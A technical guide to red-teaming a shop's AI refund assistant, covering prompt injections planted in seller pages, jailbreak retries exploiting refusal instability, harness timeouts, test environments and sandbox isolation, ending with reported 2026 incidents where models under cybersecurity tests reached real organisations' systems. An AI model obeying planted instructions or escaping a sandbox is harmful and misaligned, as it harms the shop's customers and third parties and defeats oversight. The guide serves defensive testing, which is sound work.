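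SGLang gained a deterministic mode later that month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes running test prompts 50 times in batches of varying size. One test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test produced a single output in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode made replies take about 34% longer on average with the two faster versions of the attention software. It also accepts a seed for each request, so sampled replies repeat at temperatures above zero. A red team could use this to test at the live assistant's temperature and still replay a successful attempt exactly.

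vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the program's documentation, describes a similar option that was still in beta in November 2026. An administrator switches it on with one setting, `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. It runs on newer NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the page lists the models on which the developers have verified it.

It's worth checking that list before relying on the option. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model produced for the same text under different conditions, such as alone or in a batch. It tested two versions each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, both vLLM versions and one SGLang version produced matching scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on the list, all four versions produced mismatches in every type of test. One vLLM version matched in only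 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Mismatched scores don't always change the text, but they mean that identical text is no longer guaranteed.

These modes are too slow for most live services. *CoRun* puts the loss of throughput (the text a server produces per second) at up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrives that needs a deterministic reply. The whole batch has to switch to the slower operations, and throughput falls by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification. The slowdown may be shrinking. Xin and colleagues tested two larger models spread over four GPUs and found that the existing modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token. Their own method, which keeps more of the fast operations, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as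 standard.

The shop can use any of this only if it runs the model itself. If it rents a model from a provider that offers no deterministic mode, its testers can't turn one on. Exact repetition helps a developer find out why an attack worked, but it can't show how often the attack works, because it reproduces only one of the many replies customers could receive.

### Variation outside the model

Even a deterministic model can reply differently to the same message if something else in the target system changes. Its reply depends on the whole context, and the application may add the current time, the customer's name or the latest order to that context without showing the tester.

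The model can change overnight. Providers often offer a general model name that points to their newest version. If the shop uses such a name, an attack that worked in eight out of ten attempts on Monday might fail every time on Wednesday, even if nobody at the shop has changed anything. If the developers did make a repair on Tuesday, the testers could easily credit it by mistake. Requesting a specific dated version reduces the problem, but the provider may still change the hardware, the serving software or its own filters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions that even identical open models perform differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in how the providers format prompts or compress the model's numbers to save memory.

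Some services also choose a model for each request. A router might send short questions to a cheaper model and complicated ones to a more capable model, or switch to a backup when the main one is busy. Two attempts can then reach different models under the same name. Adding a long story to a jailbreak could raise its success rate only because the router sends long messages to a model that is more vulnerable to the jailbreak. A tester who doesn't know about the router would probably attribute the improvement to the story.

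Filters also make results vary. Many are models that give each text a risk score and block anything above a threshold. Even a consistent filter on the assistant's output may block only some attempts, because the assistant words its reply differently each time. The provider can also change the threshold or add a phrase to a blocklist between attempts.

Retrieved documents affect indirect prompt injections most. Suppose the assistant searches the shop's help pages and adds the three closest matches to the context. The seller's page with the hidden instruction might rank third today and fourth tomorrow, after another seller uploads a similar page. In some systems the model writes the search query, so a small change in its wording can return different pages. The chat looks the same whether the model read the planted instruction and ignored it or never received it. Testers need the retrieval log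 to tell which happened, because only the first case is evidence of the model's resistance.

When an assistant acts in several steps, the result of each step can change what it does next. To pay a fraudulent refund, the assistant might have to look up the order, accept the fake approval, check the shop's policy, choose an amount and call the refund function. If each step has a 90% chance of going as the attacker intends, all five do so in only 59% of attempts (0.9^5). Attempts that start with the same message can also diverge early. In one, the assistant checks the policy first, reads the $100 limit and refuses. In another, it looks up the order first, finds that the parcel arrived late and becomes more likely to offer compensation. Data left over from earlier attempts, such as an order that the assistant has already refunded, can also change what the assistant does, and testers can remove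 it with a reset.

### How often refusals flip

This variation can change how far a model complies with a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 direct harmful requests, without any jailbreak technique, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies in total. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

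For each temperature, the table shows the percentage of requests whose five replies did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

Many of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped across all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Consistency also depended on the subject of the request. Counting a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed, 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent when it's unclear whether a request is harmful. Refunds may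 be similar, since the shop wants the assistant to grant some and refuse others.

An attacker who can retry benefits from this inconsistency. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one fully compliant reply among the 20. For the median combination, the expected number of tries to get such a reply was two.

The judge caused some of the flips. Larsen checked the requests for which all five replies at temperature zero were identical, character for character. The judge, running at its default temperature of 1, still gave the identical replies mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The temperature-zero figures therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how often the models changed their answers.

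In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching. Three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, answered the same prompts at temperature zero in batches of 1 to 32. Batching changed the label assigned by an automated scorer on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, but this rests on one person's reading.

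In a wider test of 15 models, the flip rate on safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more with the batch also flipped more often, so a team could compare a few replies to spot a fragile model before running a full test. Of the flips, 159 were towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases from the first test on vLLM. Of these, 22 flipped with the standard software and none flipped with batch invariance switched on. This is good evidence that batching caused those flips, at least for these three models on one type of GPU.

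*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests harmful requests in plain and encoded form, falls between these results. With greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from run to run, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes in each direction almost cancelled out, so overall refusal rates changed much less than individual verdicts. A company comparing two models by their average refusal rates might therefore see little of this instability, but it could still affect a tester trying to reproduce a particular finding.

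The rates at temperature zero differ so much partly because the studies count different things. Larsen sorts five replies to each request into three labels, counts the request as flipped if any reply's label differs, and does not remove the judge's errors. Kadadekar compares replies under different batch conditions and removes the errors found by manual checking. Neither rate would transfer to the shop's assistant, which probably runs on a larger model and faces injections as well as direct requests.

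Repeated runs can also change how models compare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) first scored several models on about 90 safety prompts, with three replies per prompt at temperature zero, to imitate a standard benchmark. Broadwater then ran the same prompts many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores in the first test had substantially different failure rates in the second. However, Broadwater defines failure broadly, to include gibberish as well as harmful text.

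Sometimes the verdict changes even though the attack's result is the same. Monteuuis and colleagues had a judge model assess jailbreaks up to ten times. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attributed it entirely to the judge. Their test set was small, in places just ten prompts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The shop avoids this problem for its first attack goal because the refund database gives the same total however many times the testers check it.

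## What should a tester do about slow, failed and blocked responses?

A judge can't score a reply that never arrives, and other replies arrive late, stop halfway, or turn out to be an error message or a login page. If the harness counts all of these as failed attacks, it can make the shop's assistant look safer than it is.

### Where the delay comes from

A customer's message may wait in a queue at the model's provider until a machine has room for it. The model then processes the whole context before it produces the first token, so a long conversation or help document adds to the wait. Each further token takes time, so longer replies are slower. If the shop runs its own model and shuts it down when nobody is using it, the first request after a shutdown also waits while the server loads the model into memory.

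An assistant that uses tools repeats most of these steps several times per answer. Suppose each model call takes 2 seconds for queueing and reading, then generates 50 tokens a second. A 50-token refusal made in one call takes 3 seconds. A successful refund might need three calls: one to look up the order, one to request the refund and one to write the reply. If these calls produce 300 tokens in total and each of the two tools takes a second, the customer waits 14 seconds. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, might add 500 tokens to every call. The refusal would take 13 seconds and the refund 44. These figures are invented, and the shop should time its own assistant because speeds differ between models, providers and times of day.

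Rate limits, a provider's caps on each customer's usage, slow down the whole test. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, in a version from October 2025, describes caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A large scan can easily reach such a cap. According to garak's documentation, a default run can involve 80,000 or more requests, and sending them one after another often takes days and sometimes weeks. At 5 seconds each, 80,000 requests would take 4.6 days in sequence, or about three and a half hours with 32 running at once, if responses don't slow down.

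### Working out what came back

Every web response carries a three-digit status code. Roughly, 200 means the request went through, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean something went wrong on the server. A model's reply also carries a stop reason, which shows why the text ended. The table uses codes from two providers' documentation, Anthropic's *Claude API errors* and Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version).

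| What happened | Evidence in the response or the logs | What a tester may mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Status 200 and a stop reason showing that the model finished | |
| Refusal by the model | Status 200 and ordinary text that declines the request | A tool error described politely |
| Block by a filter | Status 400, or status 200 with the stop reason `refusal` or `content_filter` | A refusal by the model |
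| Truncation | The stop reason `length`, and text that ends abruptly | A failed attack |
| Tool error | An exception in the log of the refund function; the reply may look normal | A refusal by the model |
| Rate-limit error | Status 429, often with a header giving the time to wait | A block by a filter |
| Timeout | Status 504, or no complete reply before the harness gave up | A failed attack |
| Expired session | Status 401, or a login page with status 200 | A refusal, or a failed attack |

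The shop's testers may not see any of these codes, because they pass between the shop's server and the provider. The application might replace them all with "Sorry, something went wrong". The testers then need the server's logs and a way to match each log entry to an attempt. Anthropic puts a unique request ID on every response, and the harness can store this ID if the application passes it on.

Providers also report blocked requests differently. Microsoft's Azure service returns an error with status 400 when its filter blocks a prompt. Anthropic returns status 200 when one of its filters, which it calls safety classifiers, blocks a request, so its *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss these blocks. Status 400 is ambiguous too, because Anthropic uses it for badly formatted requests and for some spending limits. Testers should therefore store the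 body of the error as well as the status code.

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about refusals by the model itself. *Handle streaming refusals* describes them as standard text, but an Anthropic billing guide says that both model refusals and filter blocks arrive with the stop reason `refusal`, and tells developers to check the category field to see which classifier fired. A harness should therefore keep that field. Microsoft designed PyRIT's refusal scorer to count filtered responses as refusals automatically. That is enough to decide whether an attack failed, but the shop's developers also need to know whether the model refused or only the filter blocked the response.

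Before a run starts, the tester should check whether the token limit could cut replies short. The documentation for Microsoft's PyRIT web connector includes an example request that limits replies to 50 tokens. With a limit that low, the assistant might agree to reveal a stranger's order but run out of tokens before giving the address.

### Testing the wrong layer

Testers can collect hundreds of clean-looking replies without testing the part of the target they meant to attack. Walton (2026), a security tester, writes in *LLMHaxor Update* that sessions, access tokens and their expiry still cause trouble in engagement after engagement, and that badly formatted messages can leave testers working on a different layer from the one they intended. For example, the harness might put the attack in a field that the shop's server ignores. The assistant then receives 600 empty messages and answers each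 with "How can I help?", and the judge records 600 failed attacks.

A different model may also have answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that sends a declined request to a second model. The response includes the name of the model that replied, but the shop's application may not pass it on. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model. The service identifies a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its opening messages, so a tester who replays an identical opening within that hour might be testing the second model from the start.

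Filters can fail without a visible sign in the chat. On Azure, according to Microsoft's October 2024 documentation, a request still completes if the filter is down or too slow, and the only evidence is an error message inside the response. An attack that gets through at such a moment is a finding about how the system handles an outage, but it doesn't show that the attack beats a working filter.

A block can also cause refusals for the rest of the conversation, so Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a classifier, or clear the history. If the harness leaves that message in place and sends three milder ones that all fail, the testers can't tell whether the milder wording would have been refused on its own.

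A control question catches many of these problems with little effort. Before the run and after every 50 attempts, the harness sends a question about the delivery date of a test order. Only a working assistant with a valid session and a working look-up function can give the right date. If the answer is wrong, the testers discard the attempts made since the last correct answer and find the fault.

### How missing replies distort the success rate

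Suppose the shop's team tries 200 times to get an unapproved refund. The harness records 30 successes, 130 refusals and 40 timeouts. The success rate depends on how the team counts the timeouts.

| Treatment of the 40 timeouts | Calculation | Attack success rate, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Drop them | 30 / 160 | 18.75% |
| Treat their outcome as unknown | 30 / 200 to 70 / 200 | 15% to 35% |

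The last row gives the lowest and highest rates that fit the data, depending on whether none or all of the timed-out attempts succeeded. (It is not a confidence interval, which deals with the uncertainty from making a limited number of attempts.)

Dropping the timeouts would skew the success rate because they don't occur at random. A successful refund takes more model calls and a longer reply than a refusal, so it is more likely to time out. If 60 of the 200 attempts really led to a refund, and 30 of those timed out along with 10 of the 140 refusals, the harness would record exactly the numbers above. The true rate would be 30%, so both 15% and 18.75% would be far too low.

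Resending timed-out messages doesn't remove the bias. In this example, each try has a 15% chance of a visible success, a 65% chance of a visible refusal and a 20% chance of a timeout. If the harness retries until it gets a reply, successes will make up 15/80 of the results, or 18.75%, the same as if the team had dropped the timeouts. In other cases, the bias can make the assistant look weaker than it is. When a classifier declines a request and a second model takes over, the customer waits for both, so the slow responses that get dropped may be blocked attacks.

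The best remedy is to find out how the timed-out attempts ended. For the refund goal, the testers can wait until the application has finished and then check the refund database. If it shows that 30 of the 40 timed-out attempts ended in an unapproved refund, the testers can report a single rate of 60/200, or 30%, instead of a range. For the goal of reading a stranger's order, the server's log may hold the full reply even though the harness timed out. If there is no record, the report should give the range and the number of timeouts.

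A rate-limit error on the first message is less of a problem, because the model never received the attack and the harness can start again. Errors later in a conversation cause the same bias as timeouts, because attempts with more model calls have more chances to hit the limit.

Testing tools handle missing outcomes in different ways, and their defaults are easy to overlook. *Python Scorers*, documentation from the evaluation software vendor LatticeFlow, recommends marking a timeout as a failed sample because scoring it zero would bias the result downwards. However, dropping the sample still introduces bias. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also leaves errors out of the calculation unless the tester chooses otherwise. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one result that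 the judge model failed to grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error happened while the model was working and the tester turns on scoring for errors, the accuracy can fall to 1/3.

However, Inspect still scores items that reach its own time limits, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Forty slow attempts could therefore give the shop 15% if Inspect's limit for the whole attempt ran out first, or 18.75% if the limit for a single request did.

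### Timeouts, retries and parallel requests

Many chat services stream their replies, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. A single limit on total time can cut off a long reply that is arriving normally. A harness can instead set separate limits for connecting, receiving the first piece, silence between pieces and the whole attempt. Inspect has an option to limit silence, which UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes as abandoning a streamed reply that delivers nothing for a chosen number of seconds. This limit has to be longer than the slowest tool call, since the assistant may send nothing while it waits for the refund function. An error can also arrive mid-stream after a status of 200, so the harness must check that the reply finished.

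The tester's own machine can cause timeouts as well. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains that heavy computation can freeze an evaluation program for several seconds, so that it times out on a connection that had already succeeded. Inspect therefore allows 60 seconds for connecting, compared with 5 in most providers' software. It also counts working time separately, leaving out waits for rate limits, free connections and human approval. Delays at a busy provider therefore don't use up an attempt's working-time limit, but AISI advises limiting clock time too.

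After a rate-limit error or a temporary server fault, the harness should wait and try again, and wait longer each time. Dreadnode's *Errors & retries*, from a security company's agent software, gives a typical formula:

`wait = base × 2^n + random amount between 0 and base`

Here n is the number of the try. With a base of one second, the wait for n = 3 is between 8 and 9 seconds. Without the random part, 32 requests that failed together would all be resent at the same moment and probably fail again. Requests with wrong passwords or malformed content fail every time, so retrying them is pointless. Retrying doesn't clear some rate-limit errors either. Anthropic uses status 429 for both short-term limits and its monthly spending cap, and the response for the spending cap has no header giving a time to wait.

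The table shows the settings that four tools document. Promptfoo is another program for testing applications built on language models.

| Tool | Time limit | Retries | Parallel requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 20 seconds in an example | Up to 10, with waits of 5 to 220 seconds | 5 in an example |
| garak, web connector | 20 seconds | Retries status 429; the tester can list codes to skip | 32 recommended for remote targets |
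| Inspect | 60 seconds to connect, 600 for the rest of a request | No limit; waits grow from 3 seconds to 30 minutes | Starts at 20, rises to at most 100 |
| Promptfoo | 300 seconds in its own queue | 3, plus up to 4 in a lower layer | Halves the number after a rate-limit error |

The PyRIT retry settings come from Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry*, garak's time limit from its reference pages, and the last row from Promptfoo's *Rate Limits*. In the 44-second example above, garak's 20-second default would cut off every successful refund but none of the 13-second refusals. Before a real run, the shop's team could try a few dozen attacks with a ten-minute limit, then set the working limit well above the slowest reply.

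Retries in different layers multiply. If Promptfoo's upper layer makes four tries and each leads to five in the layer below, one message could go out 20 times. Providers' own software often adds more retries, so the inference provider Parasail shows developers how to switch off the built-in ones and control retries in one place.

Hidden retries can also inflate the success rate. PyRIT retries empty responses as well as rate-limit errors. If an application displays a blocked reply as an empty message, a tool that retries empty responses may give the attack ten chances to get past the filter but record only one attempt. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of a similar effect in Inspect, where inputs that trigger errors get "re-rolled" more often than others, and recommends comparing the retried results with the rest. The harness should store every attempt, including those that failed.

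Running attempts in parallel saves time, but each one needs its own test order and customer. Two attempts that each obtain $60 on the same order would look like one attempt that exceeded the $100 limit. Inspect cuts the number of parallel requests by a fifth after a rate-limit error but doesn't change it after a server fault, because sending fewer requests wouldn't help during an outage. The garak documentation suggests contacting the target's operators before greatly increasing the number of parallel requests, since dropped requests may set off their alarms.

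The harness should also renew its login before the known expiry time and treat a login page as an expired session, whatever its status code. If a login expires halfway through a conversation, it's safer to start a new attempt than to continue, because the new session may have lost the earlier messages. Some tools carry login and session data from one message to the next. The commercial service described in Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Target Adapters* carries up to 64 kilobytes and ends the conversation if the session data grows too large.

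### When a retry pays the refund twice

A timeout only shows that the harness stopped waiting. If a tester asks for a $60 refund and the harness gives up after 20 seconds, the shop's server may still pay the money at second 24. If the harness sends the message again because no reply arrived, the assistant may pay another $60. The refund database would then show $120 on one order without staff approval, which meets the success criterion for the first goal even though neither reply broke a rule.

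The double payment is still worth reporting, because a real customer with a slow connection might press "send" twice. But the fault is in how the application handles repeated messages, and counting it as a successful prompt injection would lead the developers to look for the cause in the wrong place.

The risk of a retry depends on which request the software repeats. If the shop's server requests the same text from the model again before running any tool, the retry doesn't move any money. Resending the customer's whole message is riskier because the first copy may already have triggered a refund. Inspect's low-level connection retry avoids this problem by repeating only the attempt to connect, before sending anything. Inspect's retries of whole test items, like those in other tools, lack this protection.

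For any attack that can move money, the shop's team should turn off automatic resends. When a request times out, the harness should mark the outcome as unknown, wait for the server to finish and look up the order in the refund database. The developers can make resending safe by giving each customer message an ID and having the application return the saved result when the same ID arrives twice. The website or the harness has to supply the ID, because if the model generated one for each tool call, the second refund would probably get a new ID and go through.

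## How is a test environment built and kept isolated?

The shop's testers need a refund database that can't move real money and that they can read at any time to determine how a timed-out attempt ended. A test environment provides this through a separate copy or imitation of the target system, in which tool calls have visible effects but harm nobody.

### The shop's environment, component by component

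The test environment should run the same version of the application that customers use, with the same system prompt and filters. Only the settings that connect it to other systems should differ. These include database addresses, access keys and the model endpoint, which is the network address to which the application sends each context.

The tools need more care. It's better to keep the shop's own `issue_refund` function and replace only its last step, the request to the card company, with a program that records the refund in a test database. This program should also return the errors that the card company would return, for instance when a refund exceeds what the customer paid. Replacing the whole function with a stand-in that always returns "refund issued" would remove the code that is supposed to enforce the $100 limit, and any attack that produced a tool call would seem to succeed. The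 step that sends confirmation emails also needs to be replaced, or the shop's software might send them to real people.

The team then seeds the database with invented orders. Order 4417 must be worth at least $400, or a $400 refund could fail for a reason unrelated to staff approval. If each of customer B's orders has its own invented address, the team can also trace a leaked address to its order. The Hacker News describes a similar set-up by the security company Varonis, which gave an email agent a mailbox of synthetic business data. One plain email got the agent to forward mock keys for Amazon's cloud service and a fake customer list to an outside address, which did no harm because the data was fake.

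The three attack goals require four accounts: customers A and B, a seller, and a staff member who can approve refunds. The staff account is easy to forget, but without a working approval queue, the assistant may get an error whenever it requests approval, and testers could mistake that error for a refusal. A short program can stand in for the staff member by approving only the refunds on a prepared list.

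The planted instruction should enter through the same upload form that real sellers use, so that it goes through the same checks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, assumes an attacker who can write to at least one source that the agent will read. The attacker can try repeatedly but sees only whether each injection worked, and knows nothing about the agent's defences. The same injection also has to work on users with different requests. The shop should therefore test each planted instruction against several ordinary questions about returns instead of tuning it to one.

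The logs should link each attempt to the full context, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the resulting changes in the refund database. The harness and the judge run outside the environment, where the assistant can't reach them. The judge needs permission to read the database but not to change it.

### Reading success from the state of the system

When an attack goal involves an action, the judge should check whether the action happened. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that success in a stateful environment, where actions change stored data, requires specific function calls with correct arguments. A message that gets the assistant to refund the wrong order hasn't met the attacker's goal, even if the reply sounds compliant.

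A simple judge copies the database before the attempt and compares the copy with the database afterwards. Comparing every table, not only refunds, also catches effects that nobody planned for, such as a changed delivery address. The comparison misses refund requests that the function blocked, so the shop should count these from the tool-call log. It needs the requests to measure how well the model resists attacks, since payments only show how well the whole system does.

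The shop's other two goals leave no trace in the database, so a program searches the logged replies for the invented address or the testers' link. A false promise of a refund is harder to detect, because a person or a model has to interpret the wording and can get it wrong.

### Hosted models, local models and recorded responses

The team can connect the application to a model hosted by a provider, a local model on the shop's own hardware, or a stand-in server that returns recorded responses.

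| | Hosted model | Local model | Recorded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High if the live assistant uses the same provider and version | High if the live assistant runs the same model, otherwise doubtful | None for new attacks |
| Speed | Depends on the provider's queue and rate limits | Depends on the shop's hardware | Almost instant |
| Cost | A charge for every token | Hardware and staff time | Almost nothing after the recording |
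| Stability | The provider can change the model, filters or software | Changes only when the team changes it | Identical every time |
| Control | Only the settings that the provider offers | Weights, seed, serving software and logs | Complete, but only for stored cases |

A hosted model can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses. According to InfoQ (2025), one was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

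A local setup lets testers inspect the application when something fails. In a demonstration published by AI Engineer, Nagkumar Arkalgud attacked a sample document-search application that ran on the same machine as its model. When the first tool call failed, he checked the application's logs and code. A local model also allows attacks that use its internal numbers to improve a prompt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tried such attacks on two small open models. But it also cites a large red-teaming competition that found significant barriers to transferring attacks between open models and frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. If the shop rents a frontier model, testers won't know whether an attack that works on a small local model also works on the rented one until they try it there.

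Recorded responses let a team test the rest of the environment before spending money on the model. For example, a stored response that requests a $400 refund should lead to a payment in the test database if the refund limit is switched off, and the judge should return 1. If a stored response only claims to have paid, the judge should return 0. Recordings also let a team rescore old attempts. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models by applying the same scoring procedure to stored logs. Recorded responses can't show whether a reworded attack works, because no reply to the new wording exists.

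### Production, staging or a simulation

Production is the live shop. Testing there gives the most realistic results, because the filters, software versions and traffic are the ones customers encounter. But a successful attack there can harm the shop or its customers.

Developers use a staging copy, a near-duplicate of the live system, to try changes before release. It contains the real application code, so testers can find faults outside the model, such as an outdated component. However, staging copies tend to drift from the live system, as someone may have left a filter off or forgotten to update the system prompt. They can also keep forgotten connections, such as a shared document store or a working key for the card company.

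A purpose-built simulation is a small program with an imitation order database and a few imitation tools. The team can start hundreds of copies at once, and none needs a connection to the real shop. But the simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. If a developer writes a new refund function for it from the specification, the team won't find the bug in the shop's real function.

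The shop could try hundreds of wordings in a simulation, then confirm the successful ones in staging. It could reserve production for checks that can't be done on a copy, such as whether the live assistant has the same limit and filters as the tested one. For these checks, the testers would use their own accounts and orders and warn the refunds desk.

### Microsoft's Playground Labs

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* is a public example of such an environment, with code. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez taught the original course at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. The labs contain 12 challenges. In some, the player gets a chatbot to reveal the contents of a file called `passwords.txt` or a secret word in its system prompt. In others, the player uses Crescendo, which steers the model towards a forbidden topic over several messages. In three, the player plants an indirect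 injection in a mock web page.

The environment runs in containers, which are packages that each contain a program and everything it needs to run. A single command, `docker-compose up`, starts them all. The two mandatory components are a landing page that lists the challenges and a chat application based on Microsoft's Chat Copilot project. Each challenge has its own instance of the chat application, so it can have its own system prompt and filters. The organisers describe the challenges in one file, and a script turns that file into the configuration for all the containers.

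The optional components suit larger events. One tracks players' progress and runs a leaderboard. Another let the course's reviewers read submitted conversations, score them and give feedback. A load balancer sent requests to several model endpoints in turn and checked the providers' response headers for how many requests each endpoint had left, which kept a full classroom from hitting one endpoint's rate limit. The public version includes the code for the reviewing tool and the load balancer but doesn't use either.

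The chat application runs on the player's machine but needs access to a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the environment is only as stable as that model. In nine of the 12 challenges, players only have to extract text, such as a password or forbidden instructions. The shop could copy the setup of one instance per attack goal and a single configuration file, but it would have to add the order database, the refund function and a judge that reads payments.

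### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a research environment for studying prompt injection against agents that use tools. It has four simulated settings: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, travel booking and an office workspace. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that it has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, according to *IPIGuard* (2025).

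Each AgentDojo test case pairs an honest user's task with an attacker's task. The seller's attack on the shop has the same structure, with an honest question about a return and a hidden instruction that the assistant reads while answering it. After each run, AgentDojo decides whether the attack succeeded by applying a task-specific rule to the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls. It also reports benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. This second measure is needed because an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect security score.

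*AgentDyn* (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require dynamic planning, in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads during the task. A defence can therefore look secure on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its initial plan, even if this would make the agent useless for less predictable work. *AgentDyn* also criticises benchmarks on which a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in outside content. Its own tasks include shopping and work on GitHub, and some contain third-party instructions that the agent should follow (*StepGuard*, 2026).

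The shop has the same problem, because a seller's page may include legitimate instructions for customers to print a label and take the parcel to a post office. The test documents should include such instructions alongside the planted ones, so that testers can tell whether a new defence blocks the attack or just stops the assistant from helping with returns.

The wording of the planted text also affects whether an attack succeeds. Attacks in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases. Adding a stronger hacking prompt to the attacker's instructions raised this to 47%. An environment with a fixed list of injections can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. *AutoDojo* addresses this by having a language model write injections and revise them based on whether they worked.

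### Keeping the environment isolated

Isolation starts with the network, where the environment should block every outgoing connection that isn't on a short list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cybersecurity tests of the company's own models allow only the connection to the model and keep the access keys outside the environment. The shop can do this with a relay. The application sends its request to the relay without a key, and the relay adds the key and passes the request to the provider. An attack that gets the application to print its settings then can't reveal the key.

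Any password or key left in the test environment should be fake, or at least useless outside it. If the assistant prints a database password, the testers have evidence of the leak, and readers of the report can't misuse the password.

The team should set its spending limit on the access key, so that the limit still holds if someone steals the key. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used up a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). A limit also caps the cost if a faulty harness sends the same message all night. The testers should set the limit above the expected cost of the run, because any attempts after it is reached will return errors without testing the attack.

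Before each run, the team should test whether the environment is isolated. A short script on the machine that hosts the application tries to reach an outside website, the live order database and the card company's payment service. All three attempts must fail. The script then sends a message to the model endpoint, and this attempt must succeed. Otherwise, a script with a broken network connection would pass the check even if the rules allowed access to all three. Email needs a separate check because it may leave by another route.

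If the red team uses an AI agent to carry out attacks, the agent needs its own boundary that lets it reach only the test assistant. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where it will run, before the real evaluation starts. The model reviews the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

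### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Anthropic adopted these practices after AI models broke into real organisations during tests. Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed similar cases. All of these cases happened in cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can hack, so the AI was the attacker rather than the target, as it is in the shop's assessment. They still matter to the shop because the same network configuration mistakes could connect its testers' tools to somebody else's systems.

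Models being tested for Anthropic, Meta and Google had internet access that nobody meant to give them. All three companies used the testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In four of these runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The two organisations Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

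Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the search had missed. The company found it while collecting records for an outside review, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The delay is a reason to check the boundary before a run, since finding a breach afterwards can take months and a lot of reading.

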